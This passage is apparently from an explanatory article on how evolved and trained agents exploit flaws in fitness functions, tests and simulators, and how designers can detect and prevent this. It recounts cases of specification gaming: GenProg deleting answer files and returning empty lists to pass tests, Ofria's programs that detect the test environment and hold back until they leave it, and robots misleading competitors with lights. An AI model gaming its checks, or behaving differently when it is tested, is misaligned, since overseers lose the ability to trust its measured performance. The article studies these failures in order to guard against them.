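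The other parts of their formula show that a term's weight can be a poor guide to its influence. Spreading out had the smallest weight, 100, while being closer to the ball than the other team had a weight of 1,000. But the program checked 64 places on the field every five seconds, so in a 60-second match a team could earn up to 12 × 64 × 100 = 76,800 points for spreading out. It checked which team was closer to the ball only every four seconds, so being closer was worth at most 15 × 1,000 = 15,000 points.

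A goal still earned more points than all the partial rewards combined, which came to about 3.3 million. The largest of these, for having the ball near the opponents' goal, was at most 3 million.

### When giving up pays

Penalties can also lead to unintended strategies. In a game that drew wide attention in 2021, a wolf had to catch sheep but learned to run into a rock and die. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the ChinAI newsletter's translation of a Chinese article, the wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point for hitting a rock, and lost 0.1 points for every second it took. The designers trained the wolf with a learning algorithm rather than evolving it.

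The time penalty was supposed to make the wolf hurry. But a wolf that hits a rock after one second loses only 1.1 points, while one that chases a sheep for 20 seconds without catching it loses 2. Suppose there is one sheep, the wolf catches it with probability p, and the chase takes T seconds whether or not it succeeds. Chasing is then worth 10p − 0.1T on average, so it beats the rock only if

p > (0.1T − 1.1)/10.

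| Length of the chase | Success rate at which chasing and crashing tie |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 0% |
| 20 seconds | 9% |
| 30 seconds | 19% |
| 60 seconds | 49% |
| 100 seconds | 89% |

A skilled wolf would do better by hunting in most of these cases, but a beginner that catches almost nothing would do better by crashing in any chase longer than 11 seconds. Once it has learned to crash, it gets little practice at hunting, so its success rate may never rise enough to make hunting the better choice. This fits the designers' report that the wolves became worse at catching sheep during 20,000 rounds of training.

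An evolutionary algorithm that used the total score as its fitness could have the same problem, because it would rank genomes that crashed above genomes that chased and failed. Crashing helps because a dead wolf stops losing points for time. If the program kept deducting those points until the end of the trial, hitting a rock would always score 1 point less than failing to catch anything, and the wolf would no longer gain by ending the trial early.

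A limit on processor time had a similar result in GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. The fitness function included the limit to stop programs from running indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this case in a collection of accounts from researchers who work with artificial evolution.

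### Good scores without the skill

In other cases, an agent can achieve what the fitness function measures without the skill the designer had in mind, even though the function has no unwise bonus or penalty. Most examples in Lehman and colleagues' collection involve single agents, but a team's score can have the same flaw.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the neural networks that moved them. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and measured their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel farther.

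A creature can cover ground just by falling over. When a uniform tower 10 metres tall topples without slipping, its middle moves about 5 metres sideways, which is an average speed of about 0.5 metres per second over a 10-second trial. A taller tower averages a higher speed. Sims let the creatures settle at the start of each trial and began measuring only after they had used up the energy stored in their starting position.

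Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and at first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but also a few tall towers that scored well without moving.

Krcah then measured how far from the ground a creature raised the block that had started lowest. A tower standing still would now score nothing. But some creatures evolved into a heavy head on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times those of the earlier jumpers. Krcah discovered this strategy only when he watched the creatures move.

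GenProg's fitness function counted how many tests a repaired program passed. One faulty program was supposed to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, a condition that a human programmer would probably take for granted.

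Another GenProg experiment scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they plainly did not work. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring program treated a missing file as a perfect match.

The deletion is unusual because it helped the other programs as much as the one responsible. Selection acts on differences in score, so once every program scored perfectly, the program that deleted the files had no advantage over the rest. It may have deleted them by accident. From then on, good and bad repairs received the same score.

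An absurd design can also score well when the problem description leaves out a limit. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two designs that earlier researchers thought were probably the best possible. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the formal description of the problem did not rule out. Marc Schoenauer's team evolved maps of underground rock that fitted the measured echoes of explosions very well, but an expert rejected them as impossible because they showed chaotic heaps of many-sided rocks.

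The search worked correctly in both cases. The experts knew what a lens or a layer of rock normally looks like, so they didn't think to include that knowledge in the score.

### Faults in the simulated world

Sometimes the score measures the right thing, but the simulation allows behaviour that the real world would not. *NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives*, a video game from 2005, let players train robots that evolved during play. Players put walls in the robots' way to teach them to steer around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggling movement that exploited a little-known bug in the game's physics and carried them up and over the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

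Sims found that some of his evolved creatures exploited faults in his simulator. It calculated movement in small time steps, using a simple method that became inaccurate at high speeds. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the resulting errors drove them through the water faster than they could really have moved. Others knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that threw them into the air. Sims corrected both faults, and later creatures moved in physically possible ways.

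Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. A body falling at 2 metres per second moves 2 millimetres in a thousandth of a second but 2 centimetres in a hundredth, so with long steps it could sink well below the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed it back up. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, and these upward pushes made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers had to raise the minimum body size, change how the simulator chose its time step, and increase the damping where robots touched the ground.

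In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the plane and its pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They produced a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded these violent landings as having zero force.

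William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their energy model was well tested, but the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The model had presumably worked well for the arrangements physicists normally consider, but the search also tested many others.

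Evolved agents can also exploit bugs in commercial software. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game *Q\*bert*, using the game's score as its fitness. When the player finished the first level in a particular way, the game did not move on to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score kept rising. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's developers had not known about the bug, although people had been playing the game for decades.

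Unlike the gaps in Sims's and Krcah's fitness functions, all these faults required the researchers to repair the world in which they tested the agents. Changing the formula would not have helped much, because speed, gentle braking and low energy were reasonable things to reward.

### Patterns in the test

An evolved agent can also do well by responding to a regularity in the test. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were poisonous every generation so that a genome could not contain the answers.

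The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to eat if the last object had been poison and refuse if it had been food. The researchers solved the problem by putting the objects in random order.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-copying computer programs adapt to high mutation rates, so he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested it in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent had. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

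The test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment, so programs could no longer distinguish the two.

The copying rates still rose, though less than before. Programs could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed a task only some of the time, at random. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

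Such a gamble can be worthwhile because a mutant faces the test only once but keeps its advantage afterwards. If a mutant that passes leaves 1.2 times as many descendants per generation as its rivals, it has about twice as many after four generations (1.2⁴ = 2.07), which makes up for the 50 percent chance of removal. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking the copying rates of whole lineages in the main environment and removing any program that copied itself faster there than its ancestors had.

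### Gains at other agents' expense

When fitness depends on other agents, an agent can also do well by making them perform badly. In 1997, students in a class taught by Risto Miikkulainen wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on a board without edges. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose squares extremely far away, and it won many games by doing so immediately. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

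The network earned its score by winning, but it had not learned to play well. The distant move would have wasted a turn against an opponent that stored only the occupied squares.

Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, and each could switch on a blue light. Where robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, some of their competitors evolved to show blue beside the poison. In other experiments that favored competition, the researchers expected the robots to leave their lights off to avoid revealing the food. Some robots still lit up when they found the food, but they drove behind it, where the others could not see the light.

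These strategies raised fitness in a way the experiments allowed, since a robot competing with others gains when they fail to find food. They would be shortcuts only if the designer had wanted the robots to cooperate. Such a designer could expect individual fitness to cause trouble, for the same reasons that Waibel and colleagues' foraging robots abandoned the large tokens.

### Programs that grow for no visible reason

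Some unintended results do not raise the fitness score. In early genetic programming, evolved programs grew larger with every generation, until testing them became very slow. Researchers could delete much of the added code without changing what the programs did.

The useless code protected a program's offspring from harmful changes. Suppose one program has 10 instructions and needs all of them, while another has the same 10 plus 30 that do nothing. If each child receives one random change, every child of the short program has a change in its working code, while three-quarters of the long program's children work exactly as their parent did. Most changes to working code are harmful, so the long program tends to leave more successful descendants even though both have the same fitness.

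In other experiments, researchers let the mutation rate evolve, hoping for better results, but it often fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so lineages that stopped mutating did well in the short term but could no longer improve.

A better fitness formula for hunting or soccer would not prevent this. A genome's score determines how many children it has, but how well those children do also depends on how easily mutation damages them.

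### Why shortcuts are often easier to reach

Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving the result the designer wanted. One likely reason is that many more genomes produce behavior that exploits the loophole than produce the intended behavior.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real robots, each with two wheels and two light sensors, to drive towards a lamp. In the textbook solution, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the robot steers smoothly to the light. Some robots instead spun in off-centre loops that drifted towards it. Spinning was not a shortcut, but the researchers found that an extremely large part of the space of possible genomes led to it, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance that few genomes had.

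The spinning robots did the job well, coping better with high motor speeds and getting stuck in corners less often. But the most common way of scoring well may not be a good one. Suppose one random genome in 1,000 produces a shortcut and one in a million produces the intended skill. A search that tests 1,000 random genomes then has a 63 percent chance of finding the shortcut and a 0.1 percent chance of finding the skill.

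Shortcuts also tend to improve in small steps. A tower that is 10 percent taller falls 10 percent farther, so selection can favor each slight increase in height. Walking, by contrast, requires legs and a way to move them in the right order. A creature with only some of these may not move forward at all, so selection has little to act on until several parts work together.

Once a shortcut is common, the intended skill has to compete with it. If the towers in a population travel 5 metres, a creature that takes its first few steps and covers 20 centimetres will leave no offspring under most selection schemes, even though it might have been the best in the first generation. Kiddie-soccer may have been hard to escape for a similar reason, because a player that leaves the swarm to defend is useful only if it can stop a shot.

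Evolution tests so many genomes that even rare software bugs are likely to matter. Suppose one genome in 10,000 triggers a bug by chance. If every genome is new, a population of 100 tests 30,000 genomes over 300 generations, and the chance that at least one triggers the bug is about 95 percent. A genome that scores far higher because of the bug can then spread quickly. If its descendants double every generation, they fill the population in about seven generations.

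A population can sometimes leave a shortcut behind, as Luke's did, and may even get through a stage in which its fitness falls. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved digital organisms that could perform logical operations, the hardest of which was to tell whether two numbers were equal. Even with rewards for simpler operations, only about half of the populations evolved this ability. In several of those, some of the mutations along the way had lowered fitness, and in two cases a mutation had cut it by half.

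### How much the stories prove

Nearly all these cases come from people describing something that surprised them. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and selected 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so most accounts come from someone who was involved in the work. These first-hand accounts make it hard to doubt that shortcuts occur in many kinds of system.

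The collection cannot show how often unintended strategies occur. Nobody knows how many experiments the people on those mailing lists had run, and researchers with nothing strange to report had no reason to reply. Some of the 32 stories also describe valid solutions that nobody had expected, rather than shortcuts. In one, researchers looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk without its feet touching the ground, and a simulated robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

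Other factors make shortcuts look rarer than they are. Researchers usually publish the version of an experiment that finally worked and leave out the earlier failures. Shortcuts that nobody notices also go unreported. Krcah might have reported a tenfold improvement in jumping if he had looked only at the scores. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between the score and the intention is probably the most common way evolution surprises researchers, but this is a judgement, and they suggest a survey to measure how often surprises happen.

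The stories are better evidence about causes when a specific fix ended the behaviour. Ellefsen and colleagues came close to a controlled experiment when they changed the order of the objects and the networks could no longer succeed by alternating. Luke's change to the score is weaker evidence because he had no comparable run with the old score. The account of the wolf is weaker still because it reached English readers through a translation of a news article.

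Most of these examples are also old and involve simple systems. More capable systems still develop unintended strategies, such as the solver's idling in Zhang and colleagues' pairs of language models. Zhang and colleagues supported that finding with measurements, which most of the stories about evolved agents lack.

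## How can designers detect and prevent unintended strategies?

A high fitness score can't show whether agents took a shortcut, so the designer needs a second measurement that isn't used for selection. For example, Yong and Miikkulainen counted catches from nine set starting positions.

Testing champions in new hunts can also show which ones were merely lucky. If each of 100 teams has a 50 percent chance of catching the prey in any hunt, and a program scores each team on six hunts, a given team has a 1 in 64 chance of making six catches. There is therefore a 79 percent chance that at least one team gets a perfect score. The program will treat that team as its champion, but the team will catch the prey in only about half of its new hunts.

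Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2017), in *Novelty-Driven Cooperative Coevolution*, guarded against this when they evolved simulated predators. The program scored each team on five hunts, and the researchers later put the best team of every generation through 50 more. But they scored the new hunts with the formula that had guided selection:

f = 2 − τ/T if a predator catches the prey,

f = max(0, (d₀ − dₑ)/L) if the prey escapes.

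Here τ is the number of steps before the catch, T is the longest a hunt can last, L is the length of the arena's side, and d₀ and dₑ are the predators' average distances from the prey at the start and end. Gomes and colleagues call a team effective if its average is above 1.

Teams with different success rates can reach that average. Suppose failed hunts bring the predators closer to the prey by a fifth of the arena's side. A team that uses half the available time for each catch averages 1 if it succeeds in 62 percent of hunts, while a team that uses a tenth of the time needs to succeed in only 47 percent. The share of hunts that end in a catch would be easier to interpret, and points for closeness could not inflate it.

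### A test for three predators

The following test is for a team of three predators that evolved to catch one fleeing prey.

1. Before evolution starts, choose a measure of success, such as the share of hunts that end in a catch within 150 moves. Set aside some starting positions and types of prey that selection will never use.
2. Take the best team from every run, since a shortcut may appear in only some of them.
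3. Run 100 hunts against the original prey from the new starting positions.
4. Run 100 hunts against each of four other prey: one that runs in a straight line, one that moves at random, one that flees from the predators' average position, and one that evolved in a separate experiment.
5. Take one predator off the board and run 100 hunts with the other two. Do this for each predator in turn.
6. Watch recordings from every group of hunts, including failures and the hunts with the highest fitness.

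Here are some invented results for a team that caught the prey in 92 percent of its hunts during evolution.

| Test | Catches in 100 hunts |
|---|---|
| Original prey, new starting positions | 88 |
| Prey that runs in a straight line | 31 |
| Original prey, without predator 1 | 20 |
| Original prey, without predator 2 | 35 |
| Original prey, without predator 3 | 87 |

The drop from 92 to 88 could easily be chance. The result against the straight-running prey is more worrying because it suggests that the team relies on the prey turning, a weakness much like that of Korf's rule. Predator 3 contributes almost nothing against the original prey, so it may be a free rider. But if two predators can do the same job, removing either one changes little, so the designer should also try removing pairs.

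If two teams each catch the prey in about half of a hundred hunts, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between them could be luck. The whole test takes 800 hunts per team, which is far less computing than evolution requires. Yong and Miikkulainen's program ran 6,000 hunts in every cycle.

Removing a predator is simple when the predators can sense only the prey, as in Gomes and colleagues' experiments. If they also sense each other, their networks still need the missing partner's position as input. A stationary stand-in can provide one, although it may accidentally block the prey.

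Gomes and colleagues measured participation by counting the predators near the prey when it was caught. A predator counted as near if it was within 1.5 times the distance at which the prey noticed predators, a threshold of 6 to 19.5 units depending on the version of the task. Larger teams always had more predators nearby, which the researchers took as evidence that the teams used their extra members. But the count includes predators that only trailed along, and it misses any that turned the prey earlier and then fell behind. Removing predators from the team would show more directly whether each one was needed.

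Watching the hunts can also prevent false alarms. Rollins and Schrum describe herding predators that ran parallel to the prey to keep it from slipping past to one side. These predators might seem to be failing to close in if designers looked only at a distance measure.

A designer who keeps revising the fitness function until a team passes the test is, in effect, selecting teams by their test results. The designer can reduce this problem by holding back one group of prey for a single final test.

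### Counting only the outcome

The most direct way to close a loophole in a partial reward is to remove the reward, as Luke did with his soccer teams. Similarly, a predator rewarded only for catches gets nothing for hovering beside the prey.

Gomes and colleagues also evolved pairs of rovers with a fitness function that counted only the rocks they collected. Eight rocks were scattered around a walled arena. Each rover had two tools, and to collect a rock, both rovers had to be on it at the same time, using different tools. A rover that waited on a rock with the right tool therefore gained no fitness unless its partner arrived and used the other.

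Some of the 30 runs produced pairs that collected a reasonable number of rocks, while others never produced a pair that collected even one. When the researchers kept the rock count as the score but also rewarded unusual behaviour, evolution consistently produced pairs that collected at least three. The rovers were therefore capable of the task, and the rock count was a workable aim, but it often gave too little guidance at the start.

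Counting outcomes does not stop agents from free riding or from exploiting simulator bugs or patterns in the test. If a bug lets a predator jump across the board, its catches still count.

### Starting with easier prey

Slowing the prey at first, as Yong and Miikkulainen did, can restore early guidance even if the score counts only catches. Researchers call this incremental evolution. Gomes and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Gomez and Miikkulainen for the technique.

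The designer has to choose stages that lead towards the intended strategy. On Yong and Miikkulainen's board, a predator started an average of 50 squares from the prey and had 150 moves to catch it. If the prey flees in a straight line at a fraction v of the predator's speed, a predator that follows it gains 1 − v squares per move and needs 50/(1 − v) moves to reach it.

| Prey's speed compared with the predator's | Moves needed to close 50 squares | Does chasing work within 150 moves? |
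|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 50 | Yes |
| 50% | 100 | Yes |
| 67% | 150 | Only just |
| 80% | 250 | No |
| 90% | 500 | No |
| 100% | Never | No |

When the prey moves at less than about two-thirds of the predators' speed, a team can succeed with three chasers and no cooperation. After hundreds of generations at these speeds, the population may lose any tendency to block that it had at the start. Raising the prey's speed directly from half to full could bring back the original problem, because every team might fail to catch it.

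A speed of 80 percent may be a better intermediate stage. A chaser that starts 20 squares away still catches the prey in 100 moves, so catches remain fairly common. But a team that can cut the prey off will also succeed from more distant starts, so selection can favor cooperation. The designer can test for cooperation before moving on by removing one predator. If the catch rate barely changes, the team didn't need all three predators to pass the stage.

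Besides the prey's speed, a designer can vary the distance at which it notices predators and begins to flee, as Gomes and colleagues did. Evolution guided by fitness alone reliably produced good teams when that distance was 4 units, but rarely when it was 7, 10 or 13. Prey with short sight could therefore make a good first stage, although the researchers didn't test a sequence of stages. They suspect that earlier studies of robot teams needed staged tasks partly because cooperative coevolution tends to settle too early on poor teamwork.

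### Rewarding unfamiliar behaviour

Populations converge early when each predator has adapted to its current partners and any single change makes the team worse, as with the chasers in the pincer example. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, is meant to prevent this by rewarding behaviour unlike what the population has already produced.

The program first summarises each candidate's behaviour as a short list of numbers. It then compares that list with those of the rest of the population and of a sample of earlier candidates, which it keeps in an archive. The novelty of candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

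ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k,

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on.

Gomes and colleagues described a team's hunt with four numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These were whether the team caught the prey, the predators' average final distance from it, their average distance from one another, and the length of the hunt. A team that hovers in a cluster beside the prey might have the description (0, 0.02, 0.05, 1). A team that spreads out but also fails might have (0, 0.20, 0.50, 1). The distance between them is

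√(0.18² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.48.

If the population and archive are full of hovering teams that differ from one another by about 0.02, another hovering team has a novelty of about 0.02, while the team that spreads out has a novelty of 0.48. Spreading out is therefore rewarded even though it has not yet led to a catch. As more teams that spread out enter the population and archive, their novelty falls, and other behaviors are rewarded instead.

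Rewarding novelty alone would also reward useless behaviour, so Gomes and colleagues combined it with team fitness, using the same kind of Pareto selection as Rollins and Schrum. They tested three versions, which rewarded new behaviour by the team as a whole, new behaviour by the individual predator, or both.

Three predators, each from its own population, hunted a prey that moved as fast as they did in an arena without walls. The prey fled from the average position of the predators it noticed, and the hunt ended if it left the arena or survived for 300 steps. Each predator's network received only the prey's distance and direction. The program tested each candidate with the best partners from the previous generation, and the researchers repeated every version 30 times.

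| What selection rewarded | Result |
|---|---|
| Team fitness only | Reliable only against the prey with the shortest sight |
| Team fitness and new team behaviour | Effective teams at every level of difficulty |
| Team fitness and new individual behaviour | Unreliable even against the easiest prey |
| Team fitness and both kinds of new behaviour | Better than individual novelty, worse than team novelty |
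| New team behaviour only | At least as good as fitness alone, but worse than the two combined |

Rewarding individual novelty produced a wide variety of predators but little variety in teamwork. Gomes and colleagues suggest that the populations had too little time or incentive to adapt to one another. A blocker can learn where to wait only if its partners keep driving the prey in roughly the same way, and rewarding individual novelty encourages those partners to change.

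The researchers also tried leniency with fitness alone, giving each candidate extra, randomly chosen partners. This improved teams of two but did not help teams of three, and at three of the four levels of difficulty it could make the results worse. It may not have helped teams of three because they have many more possible partnerships. With 100 genomes per population, ten random partners are a tenth of the possible partners in a team of two, but ten random pairs are only a thousandth of the 10,000 possible pairs in a team of three. This doesn't explain why leniency would do harm, but that could be because keeping only the best score also rewards luck.

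Novelty search alone did not use fitness, yet it did better than a program that did at two of the four difficulty levels. The designers had, however, put part of the goal into the description of a hunt by including whether the team caught the prey. The first team to make a catch differs from every unsuccessful team by the largest amount that any single feature allows, so novelty search gave it a large reward.

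The method's main weakness is that its results depend on the chosen description. A very detailed description leads evolution to explore differences unrelated to hunting, while a crude one fails to distinguish between different strategies. For example, three predators at distances of 2, 5 and 40 squares from the prey have nearly the same average distance as three that are all 16 squares away, even though only the first group might include a blocker. The separate measure of how far apart the predators are helps, but it does not record whether any of them is in front of the prey.

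These experiments show that rewarding novelty can help evolution escape poor teamwork, but they do not test a fitness function with a loophole. If hovering scores higher than catching, novelty will push some teams towards other strategies, but a designer who picks the team with the highest fitness will still pick one that hovers. Judging the whole range of evolved teams on catches would be better. A wider search may also trigger more faults in the simulator.

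Rewarding novelty also does not guarantee that every predator takes part in the hunt. Gomes and colleagues found some successful solutions against the easiest prey in which only two of the three predators gave chase. These solutions are welcome if the designer wants different ways to hunt, but not if all three predators are meant to be active.

### Evolving the prey too

Teams that always hunt the same prey can evolve to exploit its habits. If the prey evolves as well, a predator strategy that depends on one habit works only until the prey loses that habit. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* gives two advantages of evolving controllers purely through contests between them: designers don't need an expert opponent to evolve an expert, and the controllers can't become too closely fitted to one unchanging opponent.

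Miikkulainen's lecture slides *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* (2026) describe a sequence of strategies that appeared when simulated hyenas and zebras evolved together on a torus.

| Generations | Strategy |
|---|---|
| 50–75 | A single hyena catches the zebra |
| 75–100 | The zebra escapes by circling |
| 100–150 | Two hyenas approach from different directions |
| 150–180 | The zebra lets them come close, then escapes between them |
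| 180–200 | Three hyenas approach from different directions |
| 200–250 | The hyenas herd two zebras |
| 250–300 | The zebras scatter and escape |

No one had to design these stages, and the zebras' countermeasures made cooperation necessary. But each strategy in the list only had to beat the one before it. Hyenas from generation 250 might fail against the circling zebras of generation 100, and only a rematch would show whether they do. Miikkulainen warns that agents may improve against their current opponents without improving overall, though he adds that in natural tasks more complex behaviour often includes the simpler kind.

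For example, suppose prey can escape to the left or the right, and predators can guard either side. If the prey always escapes to the left, the predators evolve to guard the left. Prey that escapes to the right then has the advantage and takes over, so the predators evolve to guard the right. This makes escaping to the left worthwhile again. Fitness rises after every change, but after 400 generations the predators may be using the same strategy they used after 100.

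Such a contest may also stop producing new strategies. In *Constructing competitive and cooperative agent behavior using coevolution*, Rawal, Rajagopalan and Miikkulainen (2010) first evolved teams of predators and prey with the method that Yong and Miikkulainen had used for predators alone, but this did not sustain an arms race. When the researchers gave each agent several cooperating networks instead of one, the contest continued and more advanced forms of pursuit and evasion emerged. Evolving the opponents is therefore not enough if the agents' networks can't produce strategies to counter them.

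*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* distinguishes local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress, which is improvement against earlier ones, and global progress, which is improvement against all possible ones. Nobody can test global progress completely, but testing against opponents from separate evolutionary runs gives an estimate, so the test for three predators includes prey from such runs.

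The study compared four ways to prevent cycling, using one predator robot and one prey robot in a walled arena. The simplest method stores the best robot of every generation in an archive and draws opponents from it at random. In the left-and-right example, the archive would contain both kinds of prey, so guarding only one side would no longer score well. But old opponents take up a growing share of the hunts. With 1,000 stored prey and ten hunts per test, only one hunt on average is against prey from the latest 100 generations.

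A second method removes weaker opponents from the archive, and a third fills a shared archive from ten separate populations to make the opponents more varied. The last, called Generalist, has no archive. It keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, copies ten predators, and trains the copies for 20 generations against ten strong prey. It then tests the copies against all 80 prey, including those they hadn't trained against, and keeps only the copies that do better than predators already in the population. Prey evolve in the same way.

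Each method had ten runs and the same budget of 75 billion simulation steps. The researchers then matched the 40 champion predators against the 40 champion prey. A predator's score was the fraction of the hunt left when it caught the prey, and the prey's score was 1 minus that number.

| Method | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive without weaker opponents | 0.34 | 0.55 |
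| Archive from ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Generalist did significantly better than the other three methods on both sides. Its robots also improved steadily throughout evolution, while those from the other methods improved overall but sometimes got worse.

Even so, the test revealed a flaw in one of the Generalist champions. This predator did well against most prey, but one prey moved back and forth in a way that made the predator spin harmlessly on the spot. The weakness wasn't visible in the predator's average score, which is a good reason to report results for each type of prey and to watch the hunts. Because these contests were between single robots, they don't show whether the method would also prevent free riding or preserve roles within a team.

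### Asking a language model to write the reward

Language models can now write reward functions as code. Eureka, a system published in 2023, had GPT-4 write several versions of a reward function, trained simulated agents on each, and returned the results to GPT-4 so it could write better versions.

This could find useful shaping terms that a designer would miss, but someone still has to decide which of the trained agents did best. Suppose the designer judges them by the number of catches in simulation. The program may discard a reward that leads to hovering, since hovering teams catch nothing. But if a bug in the simulator makes catches easy, the program will favor whichever reward leads agents to the bug soonest. Because the program now chooses rewards by the number of catches, that number can no longer serve as the independent test.

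The search also takes a lot of computation, since trying 16 reward functions in each of five rounds requires 80 complete training runs. The best of those 80 results will have benefited more from luck than a typical one. A designer can reduce the risk of choosing a lucky result by retraining with the winning reward from new random starts, then testing the agents against prey that neither the language model nor the training program has used.

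### Comparing the methods

A designer can combine several of these methods because they address different parts of the problem. For example, a program could count only catches, speed the prey up in stages, and reward new team behaviour, then use the separate test only on the finished teams.

| Method | What it guards against | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test with new starts and prey | Unnoticed shortcuts, lucky champions and idle predators | Extra hunts, and time to watch them | Weaknesses that none of the chosen tests reveal |
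| Outcome-only fitness | Collecting points for partial progress | Little or no guidance when successes are rare | Free riding, simulator faults and patterns in the test |
| Staged tasks | A first generation in which every team scores zero | Designing the stages and deciding when to move on | Habits that work only in the early stages |
| Team novelty with fitness | Settling early on poor teamwork | Describing behaviour and storing past examples | Loopholes in the fitness function, and idle team-mates |
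| Evolving prey | Strategies that exploit one fixed prey | A second evolving population and tests against old opponents | Cycling, stalled contests and rare weaknesses |
| Rewards written by a language model | Reliance on one designer's first formula | A training run for every formula tried | Flaws in the measure that chooses between formulas |
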